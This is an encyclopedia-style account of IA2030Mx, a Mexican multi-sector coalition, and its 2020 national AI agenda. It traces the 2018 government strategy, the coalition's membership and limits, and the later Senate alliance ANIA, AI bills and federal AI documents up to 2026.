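# The IA2030Mx coalition and its national AI agenda for Mexico

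## How the coalition was founded and who joined it

IA2030Mx is a Mexican coalition of companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. It formed in 2018 to work for a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and in late 2020 it published its proposals for one, the Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial. Governments normally produce national AI strategies, which cover research, training, data, public services and regulation, and most of the measures need a ministry or a legislature to carry them out. The Mexican president's office launched a government strategy in March 2018. Mexico elected a new president in July, and the administration that took over in December let most of the work lapse. The coalition continued, but it had no power to put its proposals into effect.

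Much of the early history comes from people who took part in it. Enrique Zapata helped lead Mexico's AI strategy from the government side and later moved to CAF, a Latin American development bank. Constanza Gomez-Mont headed C Minds, a Mexican policy organisation that worked on the strategy from outside government. In *Mexico*, a policy brief for CAF, Zapata and Gomez-Mont (2020) date the beginning to 2017, when the government and its partners decided to develop a strategy. They explain why it seemed urgent in an article for Apolitical, a website for public servants. States in parts of Asia were directing the technology, North America was leaving it largely to companies, and Europe was building a regulatory framework. Latin America had not chosen an approach, and they feared that countries without their own plan would follow someone else's. They also cite an estimate that automation could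 affect 19% of Mexican jobs, or 9.8 million, within 15 years.

### The 2018 policy report and the 2018 strategy

The government began with a study of how ready Mexico was for AI. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments on AI, wrote "Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico" with C Minds. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the Mexican and British governments commissioned it through Britain's Prosperity Fund, an aid programme, and it drew on the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who directed the AI for Good Lab at C Minds, told Malta Business Weekly that the British Embassy had commissioned the study and that the team had interviewed 68 people. The embassy may only have handled the British money, and the larger number may include experts who contributed without a formal interview, but neither account includes an explanation of the differences.

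The recommendations fell into five areas. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from a George Washington University project on data governance, gives the detail:

- **Governance, government and public services:** an AI steering group, and an Office for AI to help departments carry out the national strategy.
- **Research and development:** a national AI research centre, closer work between universities and industry, changes to intellectual property law, and a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies could share data.
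- **Capacity, skills and education:** certificates for civil servants, computational learning in schools, and more master's and doctoral programmes.
- **Data infrastructure:** continued publication of open data, datasets that represent Mexico, and an update of privacy law.
- **Ethics and regulation:** a review of competition law to take account of the value of data, and an ethics council that would issue guidelines and quality marks.

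The report's usefulness depended heavily on the next government, because only a government could reform privacy law or set up an Office for AI. Companies and universities could have carried out some of the other recommendations alone.

DataGovHub treats the report as Mexico's national strategy, and other summaries blur the two in the same way. They were separate things. The report was advice. The 2018 strategy was a much shorter list of five actions to which the president's office committed itself in March 2018, and which Zapata and Gomez-Mont set out as follows:

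1. Build an inclusive governance framework around an AI Subcommission, which the president's office would lead and in which industry, civil society, academia and some local governments would officially take part.
2. Identify how industry used AI and what it needed, through an exercise run by the telecommunications industry's chamber, and collect good practice within government.
3. Open the report's medium-term and long-term recommendations to public consultation.
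4. Support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20.
5. Keep the work going through changes of administration, and move with all interested parties towards an official national AI policy.

Martínez Pinto puts the report's publication in June 2018, three months after the launch of a strategy that was supposedly based on it. Officials probably worked from the findings before the report came out. The third action is consistent with this, since it refers to recommendations that already existed.

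Some of the programme took shape before the government left. The Subcommission was part of an existing federal body, the Interagency Commission for the Development of Electronic Government. OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* lists it, the president's digital strategy office and the ministry responsible for the civil service among the bodies responsible for a set of principles and an impact-assessment guide for AI in the federal administration, which it dates to 2018. Abroad, Mexico helped form a United Nations working group with 34 participating countries and led a Latin American group on emerging technologies.

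### Who founded the coalition

Accounts differ on who founded the coalition. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched it in 2018, following the report's recommendations and in partnership with institutions from industry, civil society and academia. They present it as the last of three government actions, after the report and the strategy. The OECD keeps a database of national AI policies, and its *Mexican National AI Agenda* describes a "citizen coalition" founded by nine institutions "from all sectors", without mentioning a government launch.

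These two accounts are compatible, since "all sectors" can include the public sector and a government can help launch a body it does not own. Martínez Pinto's description falls between them. She said in her interview that the coalition came out of the report's recommendations and that C Minds "cofounded and co-led" it. It seems most likely that officials of the outgoing administration helped bring the institutions together and that C Minds and others ran the coalition from the start. The difference in emphasis still matters for judging the coalition's independence. Zapata and Gomez-Mont were describing a government strategy they had led, so they had reason to count the coalition among its results. The coalition had outlived its government sponsor, which gave it an equally good reason to call itself a citizens' body.

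Of the nine founders, these accounts confirm only C Minds. The OECD entry gives the number without listing names, while Zapata and Gomez-Mont mention ten initial institutions and identify only C Minds as a co-founder. Tec de Monterrey's undated article *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo* describes a policy meeting that C Minds attended with several other plausible candidates. These included Oxford Insights, the president's digital strategy office, the British Embassy, the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence and the university's school of government, but their attendance does not establish that they were founders.

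The founding year is more certain, since both versions give 2018. If the government helped launch the coalition, the launch must have come before the handover on 1 December. Martínez Pinto's interview also supports an early date. When she gave it, Malta was still consulting the public on the AI strategy it published in October 2019, and the coalition had already released the results of a survey with more than 1,500 respondents from every Mexican state. Accounts that put the founding in 2019 or 2020 have probably confused it with the start of work on the 2020 agenda, for which the coalition set up six working groups at the end of 2019.

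The timing also helps to explain why people wanted a coalition. The strategy's fifth action was a plan for surviving an election, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the 2018 measures were meant to give other sectors a stake in the strategy so that it would last. Martínez Pinto named changes of administration, both federal and local, as the main obstacle to creating and sustaining a strategy. A body with members in business and academia would at least still exist after the president's staff left office.

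### What stopped after the election

Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the presidency in July 2018 and took office that December. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, priorities shifted and much of the government's digital work came to a halt. They do not discuss the five actions individually, or say whether the AI Subcommission ever met again or whether any official kept using the impact-assessment guide. The fifth action plainly failed, because the new administration did not turn the strategy into official national policy.

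In 2021 the advisory council of the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), then Mexico's telecoms regulator, published its advice on AI in *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones*. The council, made up of outside experts, had reviewed the key actions that the president's digital strategy office announced in 2018 for planning the new government's National Digital Strategy. It found that none of them provided for designing AI policy or regulation, or for coordinated, continuous work on AI.

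The council, which had no obvious stake in the coalition's success, wrote that academic and business organisations were promoting useful measures, but that these were insufficient because they lacked continuous and coordinated government action. It listed the coalition's agenda among the most recent Mexican initiatives. It also stressed that public authorities needed to act on the strategy that civil society had outlined in 2019 with academia, industry and government representatives.

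Some official activity continued. Mexico signed up to the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, and Javier Juárez, one of the IFT's commissioners, sat on the OECD's expert group. The IFT was legally autonomous, which shielded it somewhat from a change of president, and its council argued that this made it well suited to continuing national projects. But as the telecoms regulator, it could act only within its own field.

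The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, later said efforts to write a national strategy had stalled, and cited Mexico's fall from 22nd place in 2018 to 68th in an index of governments' readiness to use AI. The ranking deserves some caution because its first edition covered only OECD members and later ones covered most of the world, so the longer list accounts for part of the drop. Oxford Insights, which compiles the index, had also co-written the report whose advice the new government did not follow.

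### Members, aims and money

The coalition grew while the federal work stalled, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont report that more than 110 institutions across the country were taking part by 2020. The fullest description of the members is in Flores's *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, a case study published in February 2025 by the International Science Council, a global federation of scientific bodies. Flores lists practitioners, academic institutions, companies, startups, public agencies, media and other organisations. Public agencies could therefore belong even after the presidency had lost interest, though she does not name any.

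The figure of 110 is good evidence that the coalition reached widely, but weak evidence of how much work or money went into it. None of these accounts mentions a fee, a pledge, voting rights or any duty to adopt the coalition's recommendations, so an institution that only lent its logo would count the same as one that chaired meetings for two years.

The coalition's aims were broad and changed over time. Zapata and Gomez-Mont wanted it to coordinate efforts, give the field a single voice and keep attention on the subject. The aims in Flores's study include deepening the debate about AI and turning it into action, making knowledge of AI accessible to everyone, and adapting the OECD's AI principles to Mexican conditions. The last aim must have been added after the founding, because the principles date from 2019. The OECD entry's list of objectives for the coalition's agenda repeats the five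 actions of the government's 2018 strategy almost word for word, so it doesn't clearly distinguish the two plans.

The same entry is the main source on how the coalition governed itself. A board of directors set measurable objectives in three areas at the outset and wrote progress reports on the agenda. According to the entry, an evaluation took place, but its results are not public. The entry does not name the directors or the three areas, so an outsider cannot check whether the board met its targets.

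The only funding figure, an estimated €120,000 a year, also comes from the OECD. It is unclear from the entry who paid it, or whether it covers the coalition's running costs or the agenda as a whole. That amount would pay for a few salaries and some events, but it is far less than a research centre or a scholarship programme would cost. Flores writes that the universities in the coalition struggled to find lasting funding, and she counts the federal government's austerity policy among the obstacles to AI projects in Mexico generally.

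With so little money, the coalition depended heavily on C Minds, which supplied its staff. C Minds had co-written the 2018 policy report, co-founded the coalition and chaired its working groups, and one of its employees, Claudia del Pozo, managed the agenda. It also had standing outside Mexico, and worked with the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) to design fAIr LAC, a regional programme for responsible AI in social services. This made C Minds an efficient convenor, but it also means that the people who recommended a national strategy went on to run the campaign for one, and then wrote much of the campaign's history.

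### When the coalition was last active

These accounts credit the coalition itself with no dated work after it published the agenda in late 2020. Earlier that year Zapata and Gomez-Mont had called the coalition "stronger than ever" and reported that its members were taking part in legislative initiatives on AI. Later records concern the agenda or the people who worked on it. The OECD posted a copy on its website in January 2022 (OECD, *Mexico, Mexican National AI Agenda (2018-2030)*, 2022). In the summer of 2023 the unit that del Pozo directed left C Minds and became a separate think tank, the Eon Institute. Her Wilson Center profile, *Claudia del Pozo*, lists managing the agenda as past work.

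Two sources suggest that the coalition remained active after 2020. The OECD entry still has the status "Active", and someone must have edited it in 2023 or later, because it assigns the agenda's implementation to ANIA, a separate alliance that did not exist before 2023. But that edit shows only that someone was maintaining the database. Flores, writing in 2025, calls the coalition "ongoing" and credits it with research, scholarships and training, but she gives no dates or examples, cites only its undated website, and several times misnames it "IA2023Mx". Nobody seems to have announced that the coalition was closing. On this evidence, it was active from 2018 to the end of 2020, and its status since then is unknown.

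## How the 2020 agenda was written and what it proposes

The coalition held a national consultation and then drafted the 2020 agenda in six working groups. The main outside account of this process is the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, a chapter of OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022). The chapter is not fully independent of the founders. CAF employed Zapata, the chapter relies on officials who had worked on the 2018 strategy, and its five lessons from Mexico repeat the five recommendations that Zapata and Gomez-Mont had already published. These ties are a reason for caution in using the chapter to judge how well the process worked, though they matter little for the order of events.

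### From the consultation to the working groups

The OECD chapter describes the national consultation as one of the coalition's first actions. It was probably the National AI Survey, which *Legislación de IA*, an undated set of slides, lists right after the coalition among Mexican milestones. Its roughly 1,500 responses came from every state, but that doesn't make them a representative sample.

Under the 2018 strategy, the government was originally supposed to consult the public. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that people were to comment on the policy report's recommendations, while the OECD describes a broader consultation on the opportunities and challenges of AI in Mexico. People who comment on a text can object to a particular proposal, whereas a general survey collects opinions that somebody else has to turn into proposals. The coalition's exercise looks more like a general survey. According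 to the OECD, its findings led the coalition to develop a more comprehensive strategy, so the public gave its views before there was a draft. Neither account mentions a second round in which people could respond to the recommendations.

Drafting began at the end of 2019. C Minds chaired the six groups, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont call the work a search for "bottom-up recommendations". The groups presumably drew on the coalition's member institutions, but the founders' article does not name the participants or give their number. It also does not explain how a group settled a disagreement or identify who approved the final text.

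The few people whom other sources connect with the writing had all worked at C Minds. They include Claudia del Pozo, the agenda's manager, and Cristina Martínez Pinto, who had moved to Policy Lab. *Una transformación real con inteligencia artificial*, a draft audiobook script, introduces Martínez Pinto as one of the agenda's creators. Many others may have contributed, and a chair does not necessarily control what a group writes. The founders intended the process to be "bottom-up", but an outsider cannot easily check whether it was.

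The OECD chapter dates the agenda's publication to September 2020, while the IFT council wrote that it became known at the end of that year. The coalition may have issued it in September and publicised it later. Either way, the groups' work took roughly a year or less.

### What the six themes covered

The agenda's purpose, according to the OECD catalogue entry, was to use AI to make companies more competitive, support inclusive development and narrow inequalities, while limiting social and environmental risks. The coalition wanted an action plan that government, universities, civil society and industry could all use.

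The OECD entry, the OECD chapter's account of Mexico and the IFT council's advice list the agenda's themes, but not its recommendations, the bodies that were to carry them out or the deadlines. The themes do show where the working groups started, because five of the six came almost unchanged from the 2018 policy report.

| 2018 policy report | Themes in the OECD entry | Themes as the IFT council lists them |
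|---|---|---|
| Ethics and regulation | Ethics | Ethics, governance, government and public services |
| Governance, government and public services | Governance, government and public services | Joined with ethics |
| Data infrastructure | Data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity | Data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity |
| Research and development | Research and development | Research and development |
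| Capacity, skills and education | Skills, capacities and education | Skills, capacities and education |
| No equivalent | Mexicans abroad | Bringing Mexicans abroad closer |

The council treats ethics and governance as one theme, so its five themes cover the same subjects as the OECD's six. It also combined the two in its recommendations to the regulator, so the grouping may reflect how its members thought about the field.

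**Ethics.** The ethics group could build on the 2018 report, which proposed guidelines and codes of practice, and on the previous government's AI principles and impact-assessment guide. The OECD chapter traces the principles and the guide to Canadian models. Mexico therefore already had written ethical principles, and the harder problem was getting anyone to apply them.

The coalition dropped the word "regulation" from the theme's title. It may have preferred voluntary standards, or it may have moved regulation to the governance group; the title alone doesn't show which. The choice would have mattered because voluntary standards suit some risks better than others. The risks that the IFT council identified in 2021 included prejudices that developers unknowingly build into systems, loss of privacy and market concentration. A company can follow a code of practice to reduce bias in its own products,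 but it has much less reason to give up a dominant position voluntarily, and people whose data it misuses need an authority to which they can complain.

The council went beyond codes and suggested that the regulator consider legally requiring companies to keep records explaining their algorithms and to answer to the authorities for the results, with protection for intellectual property. *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, 2021) describes specific proposals from other governments in the region. Argentina's plan included an AI ethics committee among its goals, and Chile's draft policy called for standards on algorithmic transparency and an update of the rules on personal data.

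**Data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity.** According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the 2018 report recommended releasing government data in formats that AI systems can use, encouraging companies to release data of public interest, and supporting broadband and 5G networks. The coalition added cybersecurity to the heading.

These measures would have needed several actors. Ministries and local governments held the public data, and companies held the private data. Network coverage depended on operators, public investment and the telecoms regulator. A coalition could bring them all to a meeting, and some of its members could have published their own data, but it could not order a ministry to open a database or pay for a network. On infrastructure, the IFT council advised the regulator, which had at least some of the relevant powers, to make the case for public investment in AI and to identify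 specific telecoms and broadcasting projects that would serve policy goals.

Lack of money was probably a bigger obstacle for this theme than for any other. Argentina's plan, for example, promoted a public supercomputing cluster for researchers and companies, which the budget listed in the OECD entry could not have covered.

The 2018 report recommended computing in schools and postgraduate programmes, training throughout working life, and government support for applied knowledge of AI. The coalition's academic members could design a course or supervise more doctoral students, but they could not rewrite the national school curriculum.

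The theme of Mexicans abroad was the only one with no counterpart among the 2018 report's five areas. The council's wording, "bringing Mexicans abroad closer", suggests an effort to connect researchers and professionals who had emigrated with institutions at home. If so, this theme depended least on the state, since such a network needs an organiser and willing members, and the coalition had shown that it could recruit institutions.

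### What a governance recommendation would have needed

The coalition depended on the presidency most for governance. The first objective in the OECD entry is an "inclusive governance framework", a phrase from the 2018 strategy, where it referred to the AI Subcommission. The agenda's governance group may have changed or replaced that plan, but only the Subcommission's design is known, and it shows what such a proposal involved.

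The president's office was to lead the Subcommission, with official places for other sectors and some local governments. According to the OECD chapter, its task was to set the direction of Mexican work on AI and coordinate action across the public administration. The chapter mentions no power to approve or ban systems, fine companies or spend money.

The Subcommission sat inside an existing federal commission, so the executive could probably create it without a new law. It would have needed officials' time, a small secretariat and a president's office willing to call meetings. A new administration could also abandon it without repealing anything, by no longer convening the group.

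A more durable body, such as the Office for AI in the 2018 report, would have required permanent staff and a place in the federal budget. Congress would probably have had to pass a law authorizing the office to inspect private systems or give instructions to other public bodies. Official seats for business and civil society would also have required rules on who chose the representatives and how they handled conflicts of interest, because companies that sell AI to the government could have advised it on what to buy.

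By 2020 the coalition could supply people for the non-government seats. It could not supply the chair, the legal authority or the budget.

### How catalogues misdescribe the agenda

Much of the agenda's entry in the OECD catalogue is misleading. It describes a national AI strategy that began in 2018, has a budget and a monitoring system, and has been evaluated. The start year fits the coalition and the 2018 strategy, but not the agenda. One of the objectives carried over from that strategy is to open the policy report's recommendations to public consultation, which is odd because the coalition wrote the agenda after its consultation.

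Other fields are weaker than they first appear. The evaluation field describes only how the board sets objectives and gives no evaluator, date or finding. The field on coordination within government repeats the story of the coalition's founding and gives no mechanism for ministries to work together. Only the coalition's own board does any monitoring.

The entry also lists the Economy Ministry alongside IA2030Mx as the responsible organisation, which could give the impression that the federal government had adopted the agenda. According to the OECD chapter, Mexico included the agenda in its submissions to the OECD's AI policy observatory, but the OECD and CAF could not tell whether it was official policy and failed to get clarification from the Mexican government. The ministry may be listed only because it handled the submission, which would not commit the government to carrying out the agenda.

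The choice of ANIA as the main implementer is hard to reconcile with the OECD catalogue's separate entry for ANIA's own plan, the *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*. The initials are also confusing because they can stand for either the alliance or the Spanish words for "national artificial intelligence agenda". SECIHTI, Mexico's science ministry, uses "ANIA" for the 2020 document in its slides.

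Some of these errors have spread. The Australian National University's repository has a copy of the *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial* that it dates to 2018, and it lists the OECD as both author and publisher. The repository took its copy from an OECD page headed "(2018-2030)", which probably explains the date. That page carries a disclaimer that the opinions belong to the authors and do not necessarily reflect the OECD's views. Elsewhere the OECD cites the document correctly, with Coalición IA2030Mx as the author and 2020 as the year.

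The mistakes affect comparisons between countries. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez compare AI strategies in six Latin American states and use two documents for Mexico, the 2020 agenda and the 2018 policy report. Neither was a government strategy. The government's 2018 strategy was not publicly available for review, according to the OECD chapter. Researchers thus came to use the coalition's agenda in place of a national strategy, whatever its status in Mexico.

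### The argument over an agenda that bound no one

The agenda's main weakness was that no public body had to act on it. The founders responded that giving other sectors a stake would keep the work going when administrations changed. Zapata and Gomez-Mont also advised countries to involve other branches and levels of government so that progress would not depend on one office.

Mexico's own experience gives this argument some support. The 2018 strategy had the presidency's backing but lost it within nine months, when the administration changed, so official status offered little protection. Nor did official status guarantee a workable plan elsewhere in the region. OECD/CAF found that most strategies there lacked time frames, funding mechanisms and monitoring instruments. In the OECD chapter's comparison, only Colombia's had both clear funding and a monitoring instrument.

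But the founders' case is mostly about the survival of an organisation and its ideas, while the agenda was meant to change what public bodies did. The IFT council argued that a strategy and coordination were essential because AI involved so many authorities, across different levels and branches of government. A voluntary coalition is badly placed to provide that coordination. It can invite two ministries to agree on a rule for sharing data, but it can't settle the matter if one refuses. Zapata and Gomez-Mont called public and private funding "critical", and the coalition could not commit public money.

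Arguelles Toache (2026), in *Del gobierno electrónico a la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, examines a later project by another group without formal power. CIDE, a centre for research and teaching in economics and public policy, created a register of public-sector algorithms, which listed 116 at the end of 2024. He points out that the register binds no one and that its influence on policy depends on the willingness of public institutions to use it. But the researchers could compile it on their own and inform the public as soon as it appeared. They relied largely on requests under Mexico's access-to-information system, which gave them some leverage over reluctant agencies. The coalition had no comparable leverage, and its proposal for a government AI office would have little practical effect until a government created one.

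The coalition could at least have committed its own members to specific actions. Universities could have pledged a number of training places, companies could have promised to publish certain data or follow an ethics code, and the board could have reported publicly on which members had kept their pledges. None of this required the president's support. The accounts of the agenda mention no such commitments, so the lack of government backing only partly explains its weakness.

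## What the Senate and the federal government did afterwards

The next organised attempt at a national AI policy began in the Senate in 2023 with the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), which brings together officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. Its main promoter was Alejandra Lagunes, a Green Party senator. ANIA has a similar purpose to IA2030Mx but is a different body that started five years later. The national agenda it presented in 2024 is separate from the coalition's 2020 agenda. Later summaries confuse the two agendas, partly because their Spanish titles are almost the same.

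### ANIA and its 2024 proposal

The Senate's science and technology committee held its first public discussion of AI on 15 March 2023, and ANIA launched in the Senate on 20 April. On 30 May, in *Proposición con punto de acuerdo*, Lagunes Soto Ruíz (2023) asked the president's digital strategy office and the federal commission on information technology to report on the state of the 2018 strategy and, if necessary, update it. She argued that Mexico had been a pioneer in studying AI but had never turned its studies and strategies into a government-wide policy. The motion was only a request, and no update followed. According to UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), Mexico still had no AI strategy in 2024.

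ANIA itself had requested that assessment in June 2023 from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO has a standard method for judging how ready a country is to use AI ethically, and Centro-i, a Mexican organisation, applied it. After an open call, participants met at 18 discussion tables grouped under six themes. UNESCO counts more than 250 people and organisations among them, including legislators, federal and state officials, autonomous regulators, academics, companies and civil society groups.

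According to the assessment, Mexico was weaker on AI policy than on law. The government's digital strategy for 2021–2024 did not cover AI, and the federal budget had no line for it. Mexico scored 2.78 out of 100 for vision and institutions in a regional index, against a Latin American average of 33.68. But it had solid rules on data protection and access to information, and an autonomous institute, INAI, to enforce them.

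ANIA presented its own proposal in the Senate on 15 May 2024, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Mexico 2024-2030* (2024), a notice from Galicia Abogados, a law firm whose technology counsel had helped write the proposal. In *ANIA Mexico Use Case*, González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto (2024) count eight policy recommendations and 56 actions for carrying them out. The UNESCO method also guided the drafting, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024).

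The proposal was meant for the administration taking office later that year. According to Robles Belmont and Sued (2026) in *Imaginarios de la Inteligencia Artificial en México*, ANIA wanted the new government to include AI in the National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy. It also wanted AI taught at every level of school, continuous training for workers, more spending on research, and centres of excellence.

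Press coverage made it unclear who wrote the proposal. Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) credited it to INAI, whose commissioners had led the presentation. According to the OECD's catalogue page *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, ANIA coordinated the work in collaboration with UNESCO.

### How far the coalition influenced ANIA

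Cristina Martínez Pinto, one of the 2020 agenda's creators and a co-author of *ANIA Mexico Use Case*, is the clearest personal link between the two bodies. Co-writing a report on ANIA doesn't mean she helped run it, though, and she had left C Minds by then. CAF, Zapata's employer, published the report. The British Embassy was also involved with both bodies. It had a part in the 2018 policy report, and the OECD page describes a later project in which ANIA worked with the embassy to update the overview of AI in Mexico.

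With so much overlap, ANIA's organisers very probably knew of the 2020 agenda. But these links are between individuals and sponsors and do not show that the coalition itself took part in ANIA.

The citations are mostly to the government's work in 2018. In her motion, Lagunes Soto Ruíz cites the 2018 policy report, describes the 2018 strategy, and lists advances since then, but she never mentions IA2030Mx or the 2020 agenda. The omission may have been an oversight, because her list is careless. It dates a 2010 data protection law to 2020 and includes the 2018 strategy itself. Even so, she was starting a national AI alliance and made the case for it without citing the most recent national AI agenda, which suggests that the agenda had little influence in her office.

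UNESCO lists IA2030Mx in its background to Mexican AI policy and credits the coalition with creating the "first" national AI agenda, drawing on more than 400 people. UNESCO took this background from Apolitical's *Mexico the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy*, the article by Zapata and Constanza Gomez-Mont, so part of this recognition comes from the founders' own account. UNESCO does not mention the agenda in its recommendations on institutions.

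The evidence linking the 2024 proposal to the coalition is weaker. Neither CAF's summary of the proposal nor the study by Robles Belmont and Sued traces any of its recommendations to the coalition.

### The example of a governance body

Similar recommendations could be a sign of influence even without a citation. The most persistent is to create a public body for AI, which came up in 2018 with the Office for AI and the Subcommission, in 2020 under the coalition's governance theme, and in October 2023 in a Chamber of Deputies bill proposing a Mexican Agency for the Development of AI. According to Flores, the agency would have had technical and managerial autonomy and a 14-member board chaired by the president, and it would have written a national strategy.

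UNESCO went through the possible designs in 2024 and asked Mexico to consider at least these:

- a new specialised body, possibly with autonomy under the constitution;
- an existing authority, such as the IFT;
- a commission of ministries that autonomous bodies could also join;
- a multi-stakeholder advisory commission with enough power to affect the national strategy;
- a coordinating office within the executive;
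- some combination of these.

UNESCO advised the government to compare the possible designs for the body by their costs, the legal changes they needed and the time they would take, but did not choose one. Whatever the design, it wanted the body to have technical autonomy and the power to issue general rules, and to involve universities, industry and civil society in its decisions.

That last condition resembles the coalition's approach, but this is weak evidence that the coalition influenced it. The 2018 report and strategy had both proposed governance bodies before the coalition wrote anything, and Lagunes cites both directly. ANIA could have taken the idea from them or from UNESCO's standards.

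A proposal that only the coalition had made would be better evidence. The coalition's one new theme in 2020, Mexicans living abroad, seems to have gone no further. UNESCO's recommendations for a national strategy cover cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and work, and infrastructure, but have no section on emigrants. Robles Belmont and Sued do not mention emigrants in their summary of the 2024 proposal either.

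ANIA's own record offers no visible support for the OECD entry that names it as an implementer of the 2020 agenda. CAF's summary credits ANIA with the 2024 proposal, a training programme that reached more than 3,000 people, and a study of 14 AI projects. The training fits the coalition's skills theme, but it would fit almost any national AI agenda, and CAF does not say that it carried out an earlier plan.

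### The bills in Congress

Zapata and Gomez-Mont reported in 2020 that coalition members were taking part in legislative initiatives. This claim cannot currently be checked, because they did not name a bill, a sponsor or a member, and the earliest bill in UNESCO's annex of AI measures in Congress dates from May 2023, about three years after they wrote. Members may have advised on an earlier bill that UNESCO left out, or on a draft that no legislator filed.

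The May 2023 bill proposed a law on the ethical regulation of AI and robotics. In September, senators filed two proposals to let Congress legislate on AI by amending Article 73 of the constitution, which lists the powers of Congress. The agency bill followed in October. UNESCO noted that most of the measures in its annex had not passed.

The news site Vocero reported that Lagunes had held six working sessions with ANIA on an AI law and had concluded that it should rest on ethics, human rights and innovation. After the 2024 elections, the work passed to a new Senate. ANIA presented *ANIA Mexico Use Case* to the new Senate's AI commission in April 2025, according to Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals* (2025). Vocero reported that Rodrigo Zapata Bello, a senator for the opposition PRI, later said the Senate would study the constitutional route to a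 general AI law, so the 2023 amendments had evidently not settled that question.

Legislators still introduced new bills. In December 2025, *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025) proposed rules for the public and private sectors. Guerra Mena is the most likely channel for ANIA's ideas, since she belongs to Lagunes's party and was secretary of the Senate's science commission when ANIA presented its report. In February 2026, Ruiz (2026), a senator for the governing party, Morena, proposed a National AI Law. She argued that Mexico urgently needed a national strategy, both to compete and to protect rights, citing press articles and the consultancy EY's review of foreign regulation.

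El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial* describes a Senate proposal that followed ten months of consultation with experts. The proposal would classify offences as minor, serious or very serious, and ban both the use of AI to manipulate elections and autonomous systems capable of causing grave harm. The newspaper called it the first of its kind in Mexico, although Congress had received a bill on AI regulation in 2023.

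None of these proposals for a general law appears to have passed by early December 2026. *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA* (Castillo Vázquez, 2026) reported on 3 December that President Claudia Sheinbaum was still saying Mexico could not fall behind on AI regulation and needed to open the discussion. Some narrower federal and local reforms had gone through, according to Salazar's newspaper column *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* (2026). Flores wrote in February 2025 that the agency bill still had legislative stages to go, though her summary refers to a "newly founded agency". There is no sign that the bill has passed since.

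### The critics of the 2024 proposal

Robles Belmont and Sued, of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, compared ANIA's proposal with two OECD papers, one on national computing capacity and the other on the future risks and benefits of AI. They examined the future assumed in each document and who was supposed to build it.

Robles Belmont and Sued found that the OECD papers give the state an active role, in which it pays for large-scale computing, subsidises research, restricts dangerous uses and acts against monopolies. ANIA gave the state a smaller role. It would bring public and private investors together and attract private capital, while large-scale computing had low priority. The proposal favoured open-source software and telecoms networks over hardware. To limit harm, it relied more on training and public awareness than on regulation, and it would have monitored the environmental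 effects of data centres without restricting where companies could build them. Robles Belmont and Sued conclude that ANIA treated AI as a technology for Mexico to adopt rather than develop, and that its approach would make it easier for foreign capital to enter than for local scientific capacity to grow.

The comparison is useful but somewhat unfair to ANIA. One of the OECD papers is about computing capacity, so it would put computing first, while the proposal had to cover subjects from schools to cybersecurity. Robles Belmont and Sued also report that ANIA asked for more research spending, centres of excellence and greater technological sovereignty, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the proposal leaves out local capacity. They describe Mexican views of AI as varied and unsettled after examining only one Mexican document.

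Their point about the state is harder to dismiss, because it concerns who would pay. In the report ANIA had requested, UNESCO did call for investment in supercomputing and data centres, but through incentives and possible public-private partnerships. UNESCO went further on regulation than the proposal Robles Belmont and Sued describe. It wanted self-regulation to operate within binding obligations, and it asked Mexico to consider banning some high-risk systems.

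In August 2024, three months after ANIA's presentation, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) had published a fuller alternative, *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos*. It made 14 main recommendations for a "sovereign" AI policy built on human rights. Some of the group had represented Mexico in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, and others belonged to a feminist research network. The group wanted public investment in computing capacity and data centres, rules for police and military uses of AI, and labour protection for workers in the digital economy. They also asked for a strategy that named the responsible institutions and included budgets, indicators and ways to repair harm.

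Ricaurte and colleagues focused much of their argument on who gets to write the policy. They wrote that earlier initiatives had not considered women, disabled people, indigenous peoples, migrants, platform workers and several other groups, and that the people most likely to suffer from AI systems should help decide how the country uses them. They did not single out ANIA, and their criticism could apply equally to the coalition.

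ANIA does not seem to have published a reply to either critique. The closest thing to a defence is UNESCO's description of the 18 tables as the result of an open, plural and transparent call. This only partly answers the complaint, because an open call mostly attracts people who already follow AI policy and have time to take part. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto present ANIA as a model for other countries and stress its collaboration between sectors. Their report predates Robles Belmont and Sued's paper, and they produced it in partnership with Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in AI adoption.

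### The federal documents of 2026

On 29 January 2026 the federal government presented its own list of ten principles for the ethical use of AI, the Chapultepec Principles. According to Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), they require transparency about algorithms and a human responsible for every automated public decision. The article mentions no penalty for agencies that ignore them.

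The Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications, a federal body with the rank of a ministry, then wrote the Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial. The government presented the plan in April, but it attracted little attention until early September, when, according to Salazar, the president decided to promote it.

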